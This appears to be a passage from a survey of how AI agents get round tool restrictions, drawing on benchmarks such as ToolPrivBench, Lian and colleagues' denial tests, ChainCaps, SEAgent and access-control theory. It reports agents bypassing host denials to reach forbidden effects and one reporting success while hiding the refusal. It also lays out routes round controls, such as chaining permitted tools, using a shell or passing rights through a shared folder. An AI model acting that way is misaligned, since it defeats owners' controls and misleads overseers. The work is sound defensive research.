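GPT-5.2 turned to high-privilege tools more often after low-privilege ones had failed. It went straight to a high-privilege tool in only five scenarios, but did so after trying one low-privilege tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. This may be less reckless than it sounds, because an agent that has seen two similar tools fail could reasonably expect the third to fail too. All six tools were available, the host would run any of them, and nobody had told the agent not to use the high-privilege ones.

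Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't seem to reduce over-privileged use much. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after a safety training method called AgentAlign. Ministral-8B's harm score on a separate test of harmful tasks fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its over-privileged use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Qwen2.5-7B's harm score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, while its over-privileged use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The models had learned to recognize harmful requests, but the requests in ToolPrivBench are ordinary.

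Written instructions to prefer weaker tools helped at first, but less after those tools had failed. Training aimed at the problem worked better and had little effect on Qwen3-8B's general abilities, but the model still used a stronger tool than it needed in 27.0% of scenarios.

### Denials, faults and hints

Lian and colleagues tested agents whose host had refused an effect outright. In each of their 43 scenarios, the agent's first tool call fails, and another available tool can produce the same effect. Sometimes the failure is a denial, where a policy forbids the effect and the agent should stop and tell the user. Other times it is a fault, where the tool is broken but the effect is allowed, so the agent should use the other tool. The request and the tools are the same in both cases. The researchers ran nine inexpensive models through these scenarios, for a total of 23,056 runs.

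Without further prompting, the agents mostly responded to the reason a tool call failed. On ordinary requests, they switched tools after 3 to 30% of denials and 17 to 67% of faults, depending on the model. Every model switched less often after a denial than after a fault.

When the failure message included no reason, the models behaved much as they did after a fault. An agent also gets no reason when a tool is hidden, so it may well treat the missing tool as an inconvenience to work around. A clear refusal may be more effective than hiding the tool at discouraging an agent from seeking the same result. This is an inference, because Lian and colleagues didn't test hiding the first tool.

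They then added one sentence to the failure message, such as one saying that a second tool can do the job if the first is unavailable. Developers write hints like this to help agents get past broken tools. With the hint, seven of the nine models reached the forbidden effect in 46 to 100% of runs, up from 3 to 30%. For some models, just naming the other tool was enough.

The level of risk made little difference. With the hint, the nine models together bypassed 62% of denials of high-risk actions, such as exporting all customer records or turning off a user's multi-factor authentication, and 60% of denials of medium-risk ones. Newer models weren't reliably better at respecting denials. GPT-6 Luna, the newest of the OpenAI models tested, reached the forbidden effect in 75% of ordinary runs with the hint, while the older GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 46%.

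Kimi K3 and DeepSeek Flash mostly ignored the hint, reaching the forbidden effect in 17% and 3% of runs. But they recovered from real faults in only 62% and 43% of runs, compared with at least 84% for the other seven models. No model had both a low rate of detours and a high rate of recovery. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in several of the models, so a strong current agent that reasons before it acts might be better at telling the two cases apart.

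Lian and colleagues also tested three of the models using real software and a folder of invented customer records. A user asked the agent to put a customer list into a folder that an outside vendor collected every night. The host refused to move the file there but had no rule against copying it. GPT-4o mini stopped in all ten runs when the refusal came without a hint. When the refusal came with a hint suggesting a third tool, the model got the list into the vendor's folder in nine of ten runs, and each time it reported success without mentioning the refusal. It never used the suggested tool. It seems to have taken the hint as a sign that the goal was still achievable and found another way to achieve it.

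In 21 of 40 runs, the other two models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-6 Luna, copied the file without trying to move it first, so they never received the refusal. In the nine runs where they did receive it, neither model shared the file. In another ten runs, GPT-6 Luna declined on its own after reading that the vendor collected the folder's contents. If the owner had hidden the "move" tool instead of refusing its use, no agent would have been told about the policy, and all of them could still have copied the file.

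### What the host can do about detours

The researchers compared several defenses on four of the models in another 11,352 runs. A good defense stops the agent from causing a forbidden effect but still lets it recover from faults.

| What the host does | High-risk denials bypassed | Faults recovered from |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 63% | 83% |
| Removes hints from all failure messages | 18% | 34% |
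| Removes hints from denials only | 18% | 82% |
| Instructs the agent not to reach a denied result another way | 39% | 71% |
| Labels the denial with the effect it covers and marks the hint as advice for faults | 44% | 77% |
| Has a second model approve each later call | 7% | 9% |
| Remembers the denied effect and refuses every call that would produce it | 0% | 81% |
| Removes hints from denials and remembers the effect | 0% | 82% |

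Removing hints from denials has almost no downside, because the host can distinguish a call it refused from a tool that broke. The remaining 18% comes from agents that found the other tool by themselves. The second model blocked nearly everything, including about nine in ten legitimate recoveries, perhaps because it had to judge from the same text as the agent.

The zero in the last two rows follows from the design, since the host refuses any call that would produce the denied effect. The researchers supplied the check that recognized the effect in these tests. A real host would need its own, and detecting that a document has become readable outside the organization is much harder than detecting a call to a named tool. In the trials, the host's memory of denied effects never blocked a legitimate recovery. After a denial, it refused a later call in 61% of runs when hints were left in and in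 15% when the host removed them.

Many hosts haven't taken even the easy step of keeping alternatives out of their denial messages. In the public Gemini CLI policy files, at least 62 of 403 distinct denial messages pointed the agent to another way of continuing. Most of this advice is harmless, such as editing a template instead of a secrets file, but some of it accompanies security rules.

An owner who relies on hiding can't use this kind of memory as it stands, because a hidden action produces no denial for the host to record. The owner would have to name the forbidden effect in advance and have the host check every permitted call against it. In the vendor test, a policy that covered every tool able to write to the folder did this, and no file got through in 60 runs. The agents still tried, and GPT-4o mini attempted the copy in all ten runs that included the hint.

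### Coding agents under enforced limits

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested stronger agents on longer tasks. They ran 12 coding agents, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 89 programming tasks under three levels of restriction. The first level gave the agents full administrator rights, the second took those rights away, and the third also limited the agents to an approved list of websites and made most of the file system read-only. The operating system enforced the limits, and nobody told the agents about them, so they found out only when something failed.

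Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. On the other 82, the success rate fell from 72.5% with no restrictions to 65.1%. Agents gave up early in only 2.4% of runs without restrictions and 2.7% under the strictest policy. Most of the added failures came from agents running out of time or finishing with a wrong answer.

The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna on two of the tasks 100 times each under the strictest policy and read all 200 records. The median cost of a run roughly tripled on both tasks. They attributed 97% of the increase to workarounds, in which the agent abandoned a blocked path and either built the software it needed from source code or found substitute data. The agent still completed one task 84% of the time, but its success rate on the other fell from 90% to 29%.

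Across all the agents, about a third of the trials with complete records under the strictest policy contained at least one blocked action. Agents that hit the network limit hit it 10.5 times on average, while those refused administrator rights were refused 1.4 times on average. The researchers don't explain the difference. Perhaps a failed download looks more like a temporary fault than a missing privilege does.

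In this setting, finding a workaround was usually the right thing to do. For 32 of the tasks, the benchmark's own solution no longer worked under the strictest policy, and the researchers had to write another to show that the task was still possible. An agent that also found a working solution had followed the policy and done its job. Davidovich and colleagues measured how much the restrictions hindered the agents, and didn't test whether the restrictions were secure. Their results are good evidence that capable agents keep looking for other ways to complete a task, but not that they look for ways to cause forbidden effects.

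### A drive for power or persistence on a task

The experiments mostly fit the simpler explanation that agents are persisting with their task, not seeking power for itself. An agent that valued power for itself would presumably take it whenever it could, whether or not its work was going well. But GPT-5.2 tried a weaker tool first in 48 of the 53 ToolPrivBench scenarios where it chose an over-privileged one. In the tests by Lian and colleagues, a sentence suggesting that the task could still succeed was enough to make agents try a workaround instead of refusing. The weaker models in ToolPrivBench may simply be largely ignoring privileges.

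Developers also have reasons to encourage persistence, since users want agents that finish tasks. Lian and colleagues mention a benchmark of tool failures that includes access errors and counts switching to an equivalent tool as the correct response. An agent trained to do well on tests like that would learn to treat a deliberate restriction much like a malfunction.

Limited evidence from developers supports the same conclusion. Anthropic reported that the rare violations it found when monitoring Claude Mythos 5.1 were aimed at finishing the user's task "rather than pursuing any independent goal". The later Mythos 5.2 was less prone to escaping sandboxes (closed-off test environments) in controlled tests, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

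But persistence is consistent with Omohundro and Bostrom's argument, which is about agents that want power as a means to something else. An agent that takes administrator rights to finish a job is a small example. ToolPrivBench gave agents at most five turns, and the scripted tests by Lian and colleagues gave them six steps after the failure, so the agents had little reason to gather power for later use. An agent that works for weeks on a broad goal has more reason to, but these experiments provide very little evidence about such agents.

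An owner needs different remedies for persistence and power-seeking. A persistent agent usually starts looking for another way when its task runs into an obstacle, and stops when the task is done. Clear refusals and a way to hand the task to a person can both reduce this searching. An agent that seeks power could start searching at any time, even when its current task doesn't need the missing action. It might use a refusal to learn where the limits are, and it would have a reason not to reveal what it learned. Persistence is far more common in current agents, but an agent that was good at seeking power could do much more harm.

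Hiding an action has to work against both a merely persistent agent and one with its own motives, because both could use the same workarounds. The museum could tell its agent that only staff publish records and that it should pass such requests on to them. That would probably keep a merely persistent agent from using a note to meet the curator's Friday deadline. An agent with its own reasons for wanting the records public could still try to use the notes, the nightly program and the staff to get them published.

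## Can permitted tools be combined into the missing action?

The museum's agent may be able to publish a donor's name without the nightly program or the staff. It can read a donor record, put the name in the newsletter and mail the newsletter to subscribers. The museum had good reasons to allow each step, since the agent's job includes looking after the records and mailing the newsletter. The person who approved the tools could have checked each one and correctly concluded that it couldn't publish a record by itself.

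### Computing the reach round by round

An owner can find such paths by listing what the agent can do at the start, along with rules for what follows from what. These are the rules for the newsletter, with the hidden action included for comparison:

| Rule | Facts it needs | Fact it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent can publish records | A donor's name is outside the museum |
| 2 | The agent can read donor records | The agent has a donor's name |
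| 3 | The agent has a donor's name, and the agent can mail the newsletter | A donor's name is outside the museum |

In each round, the owner applies every rule whose required facts are all present and adds the results. The calculation stops when a round adds nothing new.

| Round | New facts | Rule applied |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The agent can read donor records; the agent can mail the newsletter | None |
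| 1 | The agent has a donor's name | 2 |
| 2 | A donor's name is outside the museum | 3 |
| 3 | None | None |

Rule 1 never applies, because the museum left "publish record" off the menu. The name gets out through rule 3 anyway.

Removing either of the other two tools would close this path. Without the newsletter, the calculation stops after round 1, and without the reading tool it never gets past the start. But with either change, the museum would lose something it wants. A less disruptive change is to have the reading tool blank out the names of confidential donors, which removes rule 2 and leaves the agent with all four tools. It would also keep the names out of the notes that the nightly program copies, though the agent could still ask a staff member to publish a record by its number.

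Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, uses this calculation to study systems built from many tools. If A is the set of starting facts, then:

C₀ = A

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ together with the results of every rule whose needed facts are all in Cᵢ

Every round except the last adds at least one fact, so the calculation always ends. Facts never disappear in this model. The final set shows what the agent could bring about, not what it is likely to do. The result also depends on someone having written down all the rules, which is harder than applying them.

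### Two safe tools and one unsafe pair

Spera calls a set of abilities safe if the calculation never produces a forbidden result. The paper's main theorem is that two sets can each be safe while their union is not. The proof needs only two abilities, one forbidden result, and one rule that produces the result only when both abilities are present. At the museum, the abilities are reading and mailing, and the forbidden result is the name getting out.

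As Spera acknowledges, the mathematics is old, and security researchers have studied combined permissions for decades. But the theorem shows that checking each tool separately can fail when a rule needs two or more facts at once. If every rule needed only one fact, anything two tools could reach together, one of them could reach alone, so separate checks would be enough.

Such rules are common in ordinary work. Spera examined 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several earlier results together. The rate was 47.4% in the benchmark where Spera inferred these dependencies with an automatic rule, and 36.5% in the one that came with labels. Nearly all of these combinations were presumably harmless, but they show that an owner can't simply forbid agents to combine tools, because much of their work requires it.

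A second result is that every subset of a safe set of tools is also safe. If the museum checks a whole menu of tools together and finds no forbidden outcome, it can later remove tools without checking again, but adding a tool requires a new check.

Spera also argues that better components can't fix the problem. This seems a little too strong, since blanking out names closes the newsletter path and requires changing only the reading tool. But the museum would have to consider the reading tool and the newsletter together to know that it should make that change.

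Combining permitted tools can cause harm even when nobody is attacking or looking for a way around a rule. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to set up a new software project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and then to publish the project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The file contains a private key, so the agent publishes the key too. The user wanted the agent to be able to copy files and publish projects. Adam and colleagues observed this leak with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, but don't report how often it happened. They argue that a fixed rule could prevent it only by blocking something broad, such as all network access, and that users would soon turn such a rule off.

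Splitting the tools between two agents doesn't necessarily help. Ji and colleagues recall a similar problem on Android phones, where an app that can read a user's credentials passes them to another that can use the internet. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes judging an agent by its own permissions plus those of every agent it can influence. In this model, one agent may influence another if the two can exchange messages, or if the first can write something that the second reads, provided their permissions span enough of the organization to pass a threshold set by the owner. The method is deliberately cautious and flags agents that could combine their permissions, even if no information has ever passed between them. The museum would therefore have to consider two agents together if it assigned reading to one and the newsletter to the other, and they shared a folder.

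### Counting the combinations

An owner who approves 20 tools one at a time makes 20 checks, but even without repeating a tool, an agent can use them in 20 × 19 = 380 sequences of two and 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 sequences of three. Order matters because the agent can leak a name from a record through a newsletter only if it reads the record before mailing the newsletter.

Agents can have many more than twenty tools. For *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 tools for an agent in a simulated software company, which gives 3,540 ordered pairs and 205,320 ordered triples. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a future in which agents work across "hundreds or thousands of tools". With 1,000 tools, there are 999,000 ordered pairs.

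Each tool can also be called in many ways, so approving a pair of tools by name doesn't mean approving everything the agent could do with them.

The number of combinations overstates the work, because most are harmless and the round-by-round calculation never has to list them all. The calculation's running time grows with the number and size of the rules. But someone still has to recognize each dangerous combination and write a rule for it.

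*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) makes the problem smaller by ignoring order and considering only which permissions an agent may hold in the same session. Their software checks every pair before the agent starts work. A customer service agent with eight permissions had 28 pairs, and the owner's policy forbade six of them. The check also found that two of the policy's rules conflicted, so the agent could never get permission to delete a customer, even for legitimate work. A banking agent with 11 permissions had 55 pairs, of which nine were forbidden.

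The software turns a ban on holding three kinds of permission together into a ban on holding any two of them. This is safe but can block work the owner didn't object to. At the museum, a ban on reading confidential records and mailing the newsletter in the same session would close the direct path. The agent would have to do the two jobs in separate sessions, and the museum would have to make sure it couldn't carry names from one to the other. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave tracking across sessions to future work.

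### A tool that runs code

Counting combinations makes sense only if each tool does something fairly specific, and a tool that runs arbitrary code doesn't. Suppose the museum adds a fifth tool that runs scripts, so the agent can resize photographs. If the scripts run on a computer that stores the website's password, the agent could write one that publishes a record, even though the menu still has no "publish record" action.

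Nobody could tell from the tool's name or description what a script can do, because that depends on the files, passwords and network connections available where it runs. If an agent can run scripts, a list of named actions describes it poorly, because the entry for running scripts covers nearly everything the computer allows.

Mak and colleagues provide good evidence that named tools can add little to a shell. They tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 174 tasks in the simulated company, giving the agents only the 60 named tools, only a shell, or both. Opus 4.8 scored 44.9% with only the named tools and 69.4% with only the shell, while GPT-5.5 scored 45.3% and 67.1%. Having both produced no detectable improvement over the shell alone.

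In another set of runs, the agents had a shell and could save scripts for later tasks. Many of their scripts did the same jobs as tools in the missing catalog. The most popular one, which worked with the company's file storage, was used in 122 of 348 runs. Other scripts, such as one for recognizing text in PDF files, had no counterpart among the 60 tools. The agents wrote the scripts to do their assigned work, and nobody had forbidden this. But if an owner had hidden the file-storage tools as a safeguard, the agents would have replaced them in the course of that work.

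While developing the tests, Mak and colleagues also found that some agents with a shell took shortcuts. Some got answers from the benchmark's public code repository, and some read files about the simulated coworkers instead of asking them. The researchers stopped this by blocking network access to the repository and encrypting the files. Both measures removed authority from the agents. Changing the tool menu could not have prevented the shortcuts without removing the shell, which was its only entry.

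However, an agent can write code without full access to a computer. Mak and colleagues also tested programs that could call only the 60 approved tools, with no shell or other way to act. Opus 4.8 scored 52.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 45.1%, much closer to their results with the named tools than to those with a shell. The restriction lowered scores less on a second benchmark of 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, where a shell scored about 7 to 8 points higher than restricted programs. With such programs, the list of approved tools still limits what an agent can do, but the agent can easily chain those tools together. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* recommends presenting tools to agents as code largely for this reason, since a program can process data between calls without sending all of it through the model.

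Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, restrict the code itself. Their agents write in a form of Scala that tracks what each part of a program can do. The language can require the part that handles classified data to have no effect on anything outside it, so that part can't send the data anywhere. The researchers found no significant loss in task performance. An owner can therefore let an agent run code and still limit what the code does, provided the agent has no shell that would let it avoid the language's checks.

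### ChainCaps: permissions that travel with the data

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches permissions to data as well as to tools. It uses the term "permission laundering" for a chain of allowed calls that sends data somewhere it shouldn't go. In its example, an agent leaks salary data through calls that are each permitted. The agent reads a salary spreadsheet, combines it with public figures, summarizes the result and emails the summary to people outside the company.

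ChainCaps is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and handles every call and result. It gives each piece of data a budget, which is the set of destinations the data may still reach. A destination consists of an operation, such as sending email, and a scope, such as a particular mailing list. Permission for a broad scope includes every narrower scope within it.

The proxy follows three rules:

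1. A value that comes from a source, such as a file, starts with the budget that the owner assigned to that source.
2. A value that a tool makes from other values gets only the destinations that all of their budgets share, and the tool's own description can narrow the result further.
3. A call that would send something to a destination can go ahead only if that destination is in the budget of every value that contributed to it.

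For a tool t that turns values x₁ to xₖ into a new value y, the second rule is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

Here B is a value's budget, Pass(t) is the most that tool t lets through, and ∩ keeps only what the sets have in common.

The museum could use these budgets:

| Value | Permitted destinations |
|---|---|
| Exhibition calendar | Staff, newsletter subscribers |
| Confidential donor record | Staff |
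| Newsletter draft made from both | Staff |

The agent can show the draft to staff. If it tries to mail the draft to subscribers, the proxy blocks the call, because the donor record's budget doesn't include "newsletter subscribers", so the draft's budget doesn't either. A newsletter made from the calendar alone would go out as usual.

The non-amplification theorem generalizes this. If ChainCaps allows a call without a special exception, the call's destination was in the starting budget of every source that contributed to it. Values start with their sources' budgets, and each later step can only keep or remove destinations. A destination missing from one source's budget therefore can't reappear further down the chain, so the third rule can't allow a call to it.

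However many times the agent summarizes, translates or reformats the donor record, it still can't send the result to subscribers. This also avoids most of the counting problem. An owner with 20 tools has to describe each one and assign budgets to their sources, and the proxy applies the same rule to all 6,840 triples and to longer chains.

The second rule is harder to apply to the model's output, because nobody can tell which parts of its context influenced a sentence it wrote. ChainCaps therefore keeps one budget for the whole context and narrows it whenever a new value comes in. Once the museum's agent has read a confidential record, everything it writes inherits the restriction, including a newsletter that mentions no donors. Resetting this budget between tasks reduced false alarms on difficult legitimate tasks from 45% to 20%. The owner can also approve a release with a signed, single-use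 exception, for instance if a donor agrees to a public thank-you.

Marking data only "secret" or "public" would be less flexible than using a budget. Ten independent destinations allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of permissions. A system that gives each value a single label would need 1,024 different labels to distinguish them, while a budget needs only ten yes-or-no entries, one per destination.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) describes another system that labels data. In five test cases, an agent tried to send data to an approved destination without permission to share that data. A list of approved tools allowed all five attempts, while DelegateGuard blocked them. But DelegateGuard needs a separate check on content when an agent is allowed to send data to a destination that outsiders can see, such as a newsletter.

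### How well ChainCaps worked

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 56 attack tasks and 26 ordinary ones. They ran each task three times with each of five models, with and without the proxy. They counted an attack as successful if restricted data reached a destination outside its source's budget or was used to authorize one.

| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with ChainCaps | Ordinary tasks completed with ChainCaps |
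|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

Every model completed all the ordinary tasks without the proxy, and adding it prevented very little of that work. The researchers chose the attacks to test combinations of tools, so the high rates in the first column don't show how often ordinary agents leak data. Newer models might resist more of the attacks without the proxy.

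They also replayed recorded runs through ChainCaps and simplified versions of two earlier defenses. One of these uses a single secrecy label per value, and the other isolates each tool call. On the GPT-5.1 runs, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of the recorded attacks, compared with 16.1% and 10.1% for the other two. This supports tracking destinations, but it isn't a fair ranking of the complete systems. In further tests, removing the rule that intersects budgets reduced the share of blocked attacks by 17 percentage points, more than removing any other part.

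The results depended heavily on the tool manifests, which describe where data comes from and where each tool can send it. In a separate test, the proxy blocked every attack and let every ordinary task finish when experts wrote the manifests. With manifests written from a checklist, it blocked 90.9% of attacks and still let every ordinary task finish. With naive manifests, it blocked 27.3% of attacks and let half the ordinary tasks finish. These percentages would fit a test with as few as 11 attacks, so the exact figures may be imprecise, but the gap between expert and naive manifests is very large.

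An owner may struggle to write an accurate manifest, because a tool can do things that its documentation leaves out. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool that writes a file and also sends a record of each write to a metrics system. They propose using software to analyze a tool's code and find all its effects, then limiting those effects with small sandboxes inside the tool. Their prototype found unprotected effects in a real tool server, but the work is at an early stage, and the method needs the tool's developer to cooperate.

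Even with perfect manifests, ChainCaps tracks only data that passes visibly through the proxy. Jiang and colleagues exclude:

- covert channels, where information travels through something other than the data itself, such as the timing of calls
- information that passes through the model's hidden internal state
- tool servers that an attacker controls
- effects that happen in the operating system, below the proxy

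The last of these helps explain why some attacks still succeeded. Seven of the 12 kinds of attack failed every time, including those that mixed data from several sources. Most of the successful attacks used scripts or the shell, or planted instructions in content the agent read. Giving an agent a shell therefore weakens ChainCaps as well as the menu. Jiang and colleagues recommend adding operating system or network controls for these cases.

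### SEAgent: rules about routes

Ji and colleagues' defense, SEAgent, also tracks information as it moves between tools, but it labels the tools rather than the values. As the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases, with arrows showing where information has gone. Each tool has fixed labels that describe, for example, whether it reads or writes, how sensitive its action is, and whether it returns personal data. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph against the owner's rules and then blocks the call, allows it or asks the user.

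One of the rules in Ji and colleagues' tests blocks the email tool if the information could have come from a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data. The museum has nearly the same problem, so it would label its record-reading tool as sensitive and personal, then write the same rule for the newsletter. The rule applies however many steps there are between reading the records and sending the newsletter.

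Labeling a tool is simpler than giving every source a budget, but less precise. After the agent had read any record, even a public one, SEAgent would block the newsletter unless the museum wrote a rule distinguishing between records. ChainCaps could give each record its own budget, but the difference may be smaller in practice, because a single confidential record narrows the budget for everything the agent writes afterwards.

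SEAgent clears the agent's context and the graph after each user request to deal with old information. If a later request needs something from an earlier one, a separate model retrieves it, and SEAgent restores the arrows showing where it came from. The museum's agent could therefore read a donor record on Monday and write an unrelated newsletter on Tuesday. If the separate model retrieved the record for the newsletter, the rule would apply again.

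On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced attack success from 39.1% to zero. It also stopped every data-theft attack in InjecAgent, another benchmark of prompt injections, where an unprotected agent leaked data in 43 to 46% of cases. The InjecAgent result is less impressive than it looks because all of those attacks sent the data through the same email tool, and the rule specifically covered that kind of tool. SEAgent raised only two false alarms in a test based on 214 ordinary tasks, both after the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia, which the researchers had labeled unverified.

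SEAgent allows any call that no rule covers. If the museum wrote a rule for email but forgot that the newsletter was a separate tool, the agent could send the donor's name through it. ChainCaps forbids an undescribed tool that seems able to send data, so the same oversight would more likely stop the newsletter from going out.

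## Can anyone check in advance what the remaining actions allow?

The round-by-round calculation for the museum's newsletter relies on a fixed list of possible facts. A working agent may go beyond such a list, because it can create notes and folders, and on some hosts it can start other agents, which may hold permissions of their own and pass them on. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have asked whether anyone can predict what such a system allows, and usually whether a party could ever gain a right that it doesn't have now.

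### The access matrix

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this question with an access matrix, a table of who may do what. Each row is a subject, meaning an active party such as a user or a running program. Each column is an object, such as a file, and subjects can be objects too. The cell where they meet lists the subject's rights over the object. The museum's matrix might look like this:

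| | Donor records | Notes | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | read | read, write | |
| Nightly program | | read | write |
| Staff | own, read, write | read, write | own, write |

The agent's empty cell under "Website" represents the missing "publish record" action.

A system also has commands that change the table. A command checks for certain rights in certain cells. If they are all there, it carries out a short list of operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, a command for sharing a file might check that one party owns the file and then enter "read" in another party's cell for that file.

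A starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can enter that right in a cell that lacked it. Nearly every useful system fails this test, because owners are supposed to be able to share their files. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted parties from the table before applying the test. The museum would remove its staff from the table, then check whether "write" could appear in the agent's cell for the website.

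### Why no procedure works for every system

Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can answer the safety question correctly for every system. Their proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any program by reading and writing symbols on a tape, one square at a time.

- Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order.
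- The symbol on a square becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
- The machine's internal state becomes another such right, held by the subject for the square that the machine is reading.
- Each move of the machine becomes a command that tests for the current state and symbol, deletes them and enters the new ones. If the machine moves past the last square, the command creates a new subject.

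The machine stops when it reaches its final state, so the right that represents the final state appears in the table only if the machine stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever stop. A procedure that always answered the safety question would also determine whether each machine stops, so it can't exist.

Using a different procedure for each system doesn't help either. A system with one fixed set of commands can imitate a machine that runs any program, and no procedure can answer the question for all of that system's starting tables.

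Many individual systems are still easy to check. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li describe one with six commands and a user, Alice, who owns a file. The only command that grants "read" requires the granter to have "read" already. Nobody has it at the start, so nobody can ever get it, however many files and users Alice creates.

### Restrictions that make the question answerable

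Researchers have looked for restrictions under which a procedure always works. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* reviews several, and Harrison and colleagues proved the first two results below.

| Restriction on the system | Does a procedure always give the answer? |
|---|---|
| Each command performs a single operation | Yes |
| No command creates anything | Yes, but it may take far too long |
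| No command deletes or destroys anything | No |
| No command deletes or destroys anything, and each tests for at most two rights | No |
| No command deletes or destroys anything, and each tests for only one right | Yes |
| New subjects never have more rights than their creator, and different types of subject can't create each other in a circle | Yes, for a limited set of operations |

The first restriction is unrealistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li found a mistake, copied by several textbooks, in the original analysis of such systems, but their corrected proof reaches the same result. They also proved that no general procedure can answer more specific questions, such as the museum's question about one right in one cell.

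In a sense, the second restriction applies to every real computer, because finite memory limits how many objects can be created. The question can therefore always be answered in principle, but Harrison and colleagues showed that finding the answer probably takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the table.

The difference between one test and two resembles Spera's result about tools, where separate checks fail when a rule needs two facts at once. The last restriction could suit an owner whose agent starts helper agents. The owner would give each helper no more permissions than the agent that started it has, and stop one type of helper from creating another type that could create the first.

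### The take-grant model

The take-grant model fixes the rules in advance instead of letting designers write their own commands. Lipton and Snyder (1977) gave a procedure for it that takes linear time, which means that doubling the size of the system roughly doubles the work. It draws the system as a graph, with an arrow from one party to another for each set of rights. There are four rules:

- Take: a subject with the "take" right over something can take any right that thing holds.
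- Grant: a subject with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the subject holds.
- Create: a subject can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can give up its own rights over something.

Suppose the museum adds a second agent to maintain its website. This website agent has the "publish" right over the website, and the records agent has the "grant" right over the website agent. The records agent can apparently only give rights away. But it can acquire "publish" in four steps, adapted from an example by Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*:

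| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records agent | Creates a folder and has "take" and "grant" rights over it |
| 2 | Records agent | Gives the website agent the "grant" right over the folder |
| 3 | Website agent | Gives the folder its "publish" right over the website |
| 4 | Records agent | Takes the "publish" right from the folder |

The final graph has four nodes: the two agents, the folder and the website. Anyone who can open a folder that holds a right can use that right, just as they could use a password saved in the folder.

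The museum can learn that this is possible without finding the steps. If every party is a subject, a party can acquire a right exactly when some party already holds it and a chain of "take" or "grant" arrows connects the two, whichever way each arrow points. Here, a single "grant" arrow connects the agents, so the transfer is possible. Passive objects in the chain add further conditions, but the test still takes linear time, even though subjects can create unlimited new objects.

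Parisel makes a similar assumption about AI agents and treats any communication channel as two-way. An agent that only receives tasks from another can still influence the sender through the results it returns.

The third step needs the website agent's cooperation. Snyder also gives a test for whether a right can be stolen, meaning obtained without any original holder giving it away. To steal "publish", the records agent would need a "take" right over the website agent, and nobody in this graph has one to pass on. The museum is therefore safe if it can count on the website agent never to grant "publish". By Snyder's method, at least two parties must act here, so an attacker would have to influence both agents.

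This test is easy, but the four rules can't express a policy such as "publish only after two staff members approve", which a designer could write as a command in an access matrix.

Nor does the transfer of rights cover everything that the museum cares about, because a donor's name can get out without any right changing hands. Bishop adds rules for information, three of which apply to the original museum:

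1. The agent writes notes that the nightly program reads, so information can pass from the agent to the program.
2. The agent reads donor records, so the program can receive their contents through the agent.
3. The program writes to the website, so those contents can reach the website.

Bishop treats every possible transfer as if it had happened. The museum could therefore find this path before the agent uses it, if someone had included the nightly program in the graph. A covert channel left out of the graph would not show up.

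### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied the same kind of reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Suppose a procedure could tell whether running any given program would harm people. For any program T, we could write a new program that simulates T, then does something harmful once T finishes. The new program causes harm exactly when T finishes, so the procedure could tell, for every program, whether it finishes. Turing showed that this is impossible. They concluded that no containment program can correctly decide, for every possible AI, whether that AI will do harm.

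The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that must give the right answer about every program. A more cautious checker could reject any program it can't prove harmless. It would never let a harmful program through, but it would also reject many harmless ones. Harrison and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about operating systems and wrote that people verifying them "must consider restricted cases (or individual cases)". They compared this to the grammars of programming languages. No single procedure can determine, for any given grammar, whether it is ambiguous, but the grammars of most programming languages pass a standard test that rules out ambiguity.

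In the proof, the new program also has a harmful action it can take. If the program runs on a machine with no means of taking that action, it can't cause that harm whether or not T finishes. An owner who removes the necessary authority doesn't have to predict what the program will do.

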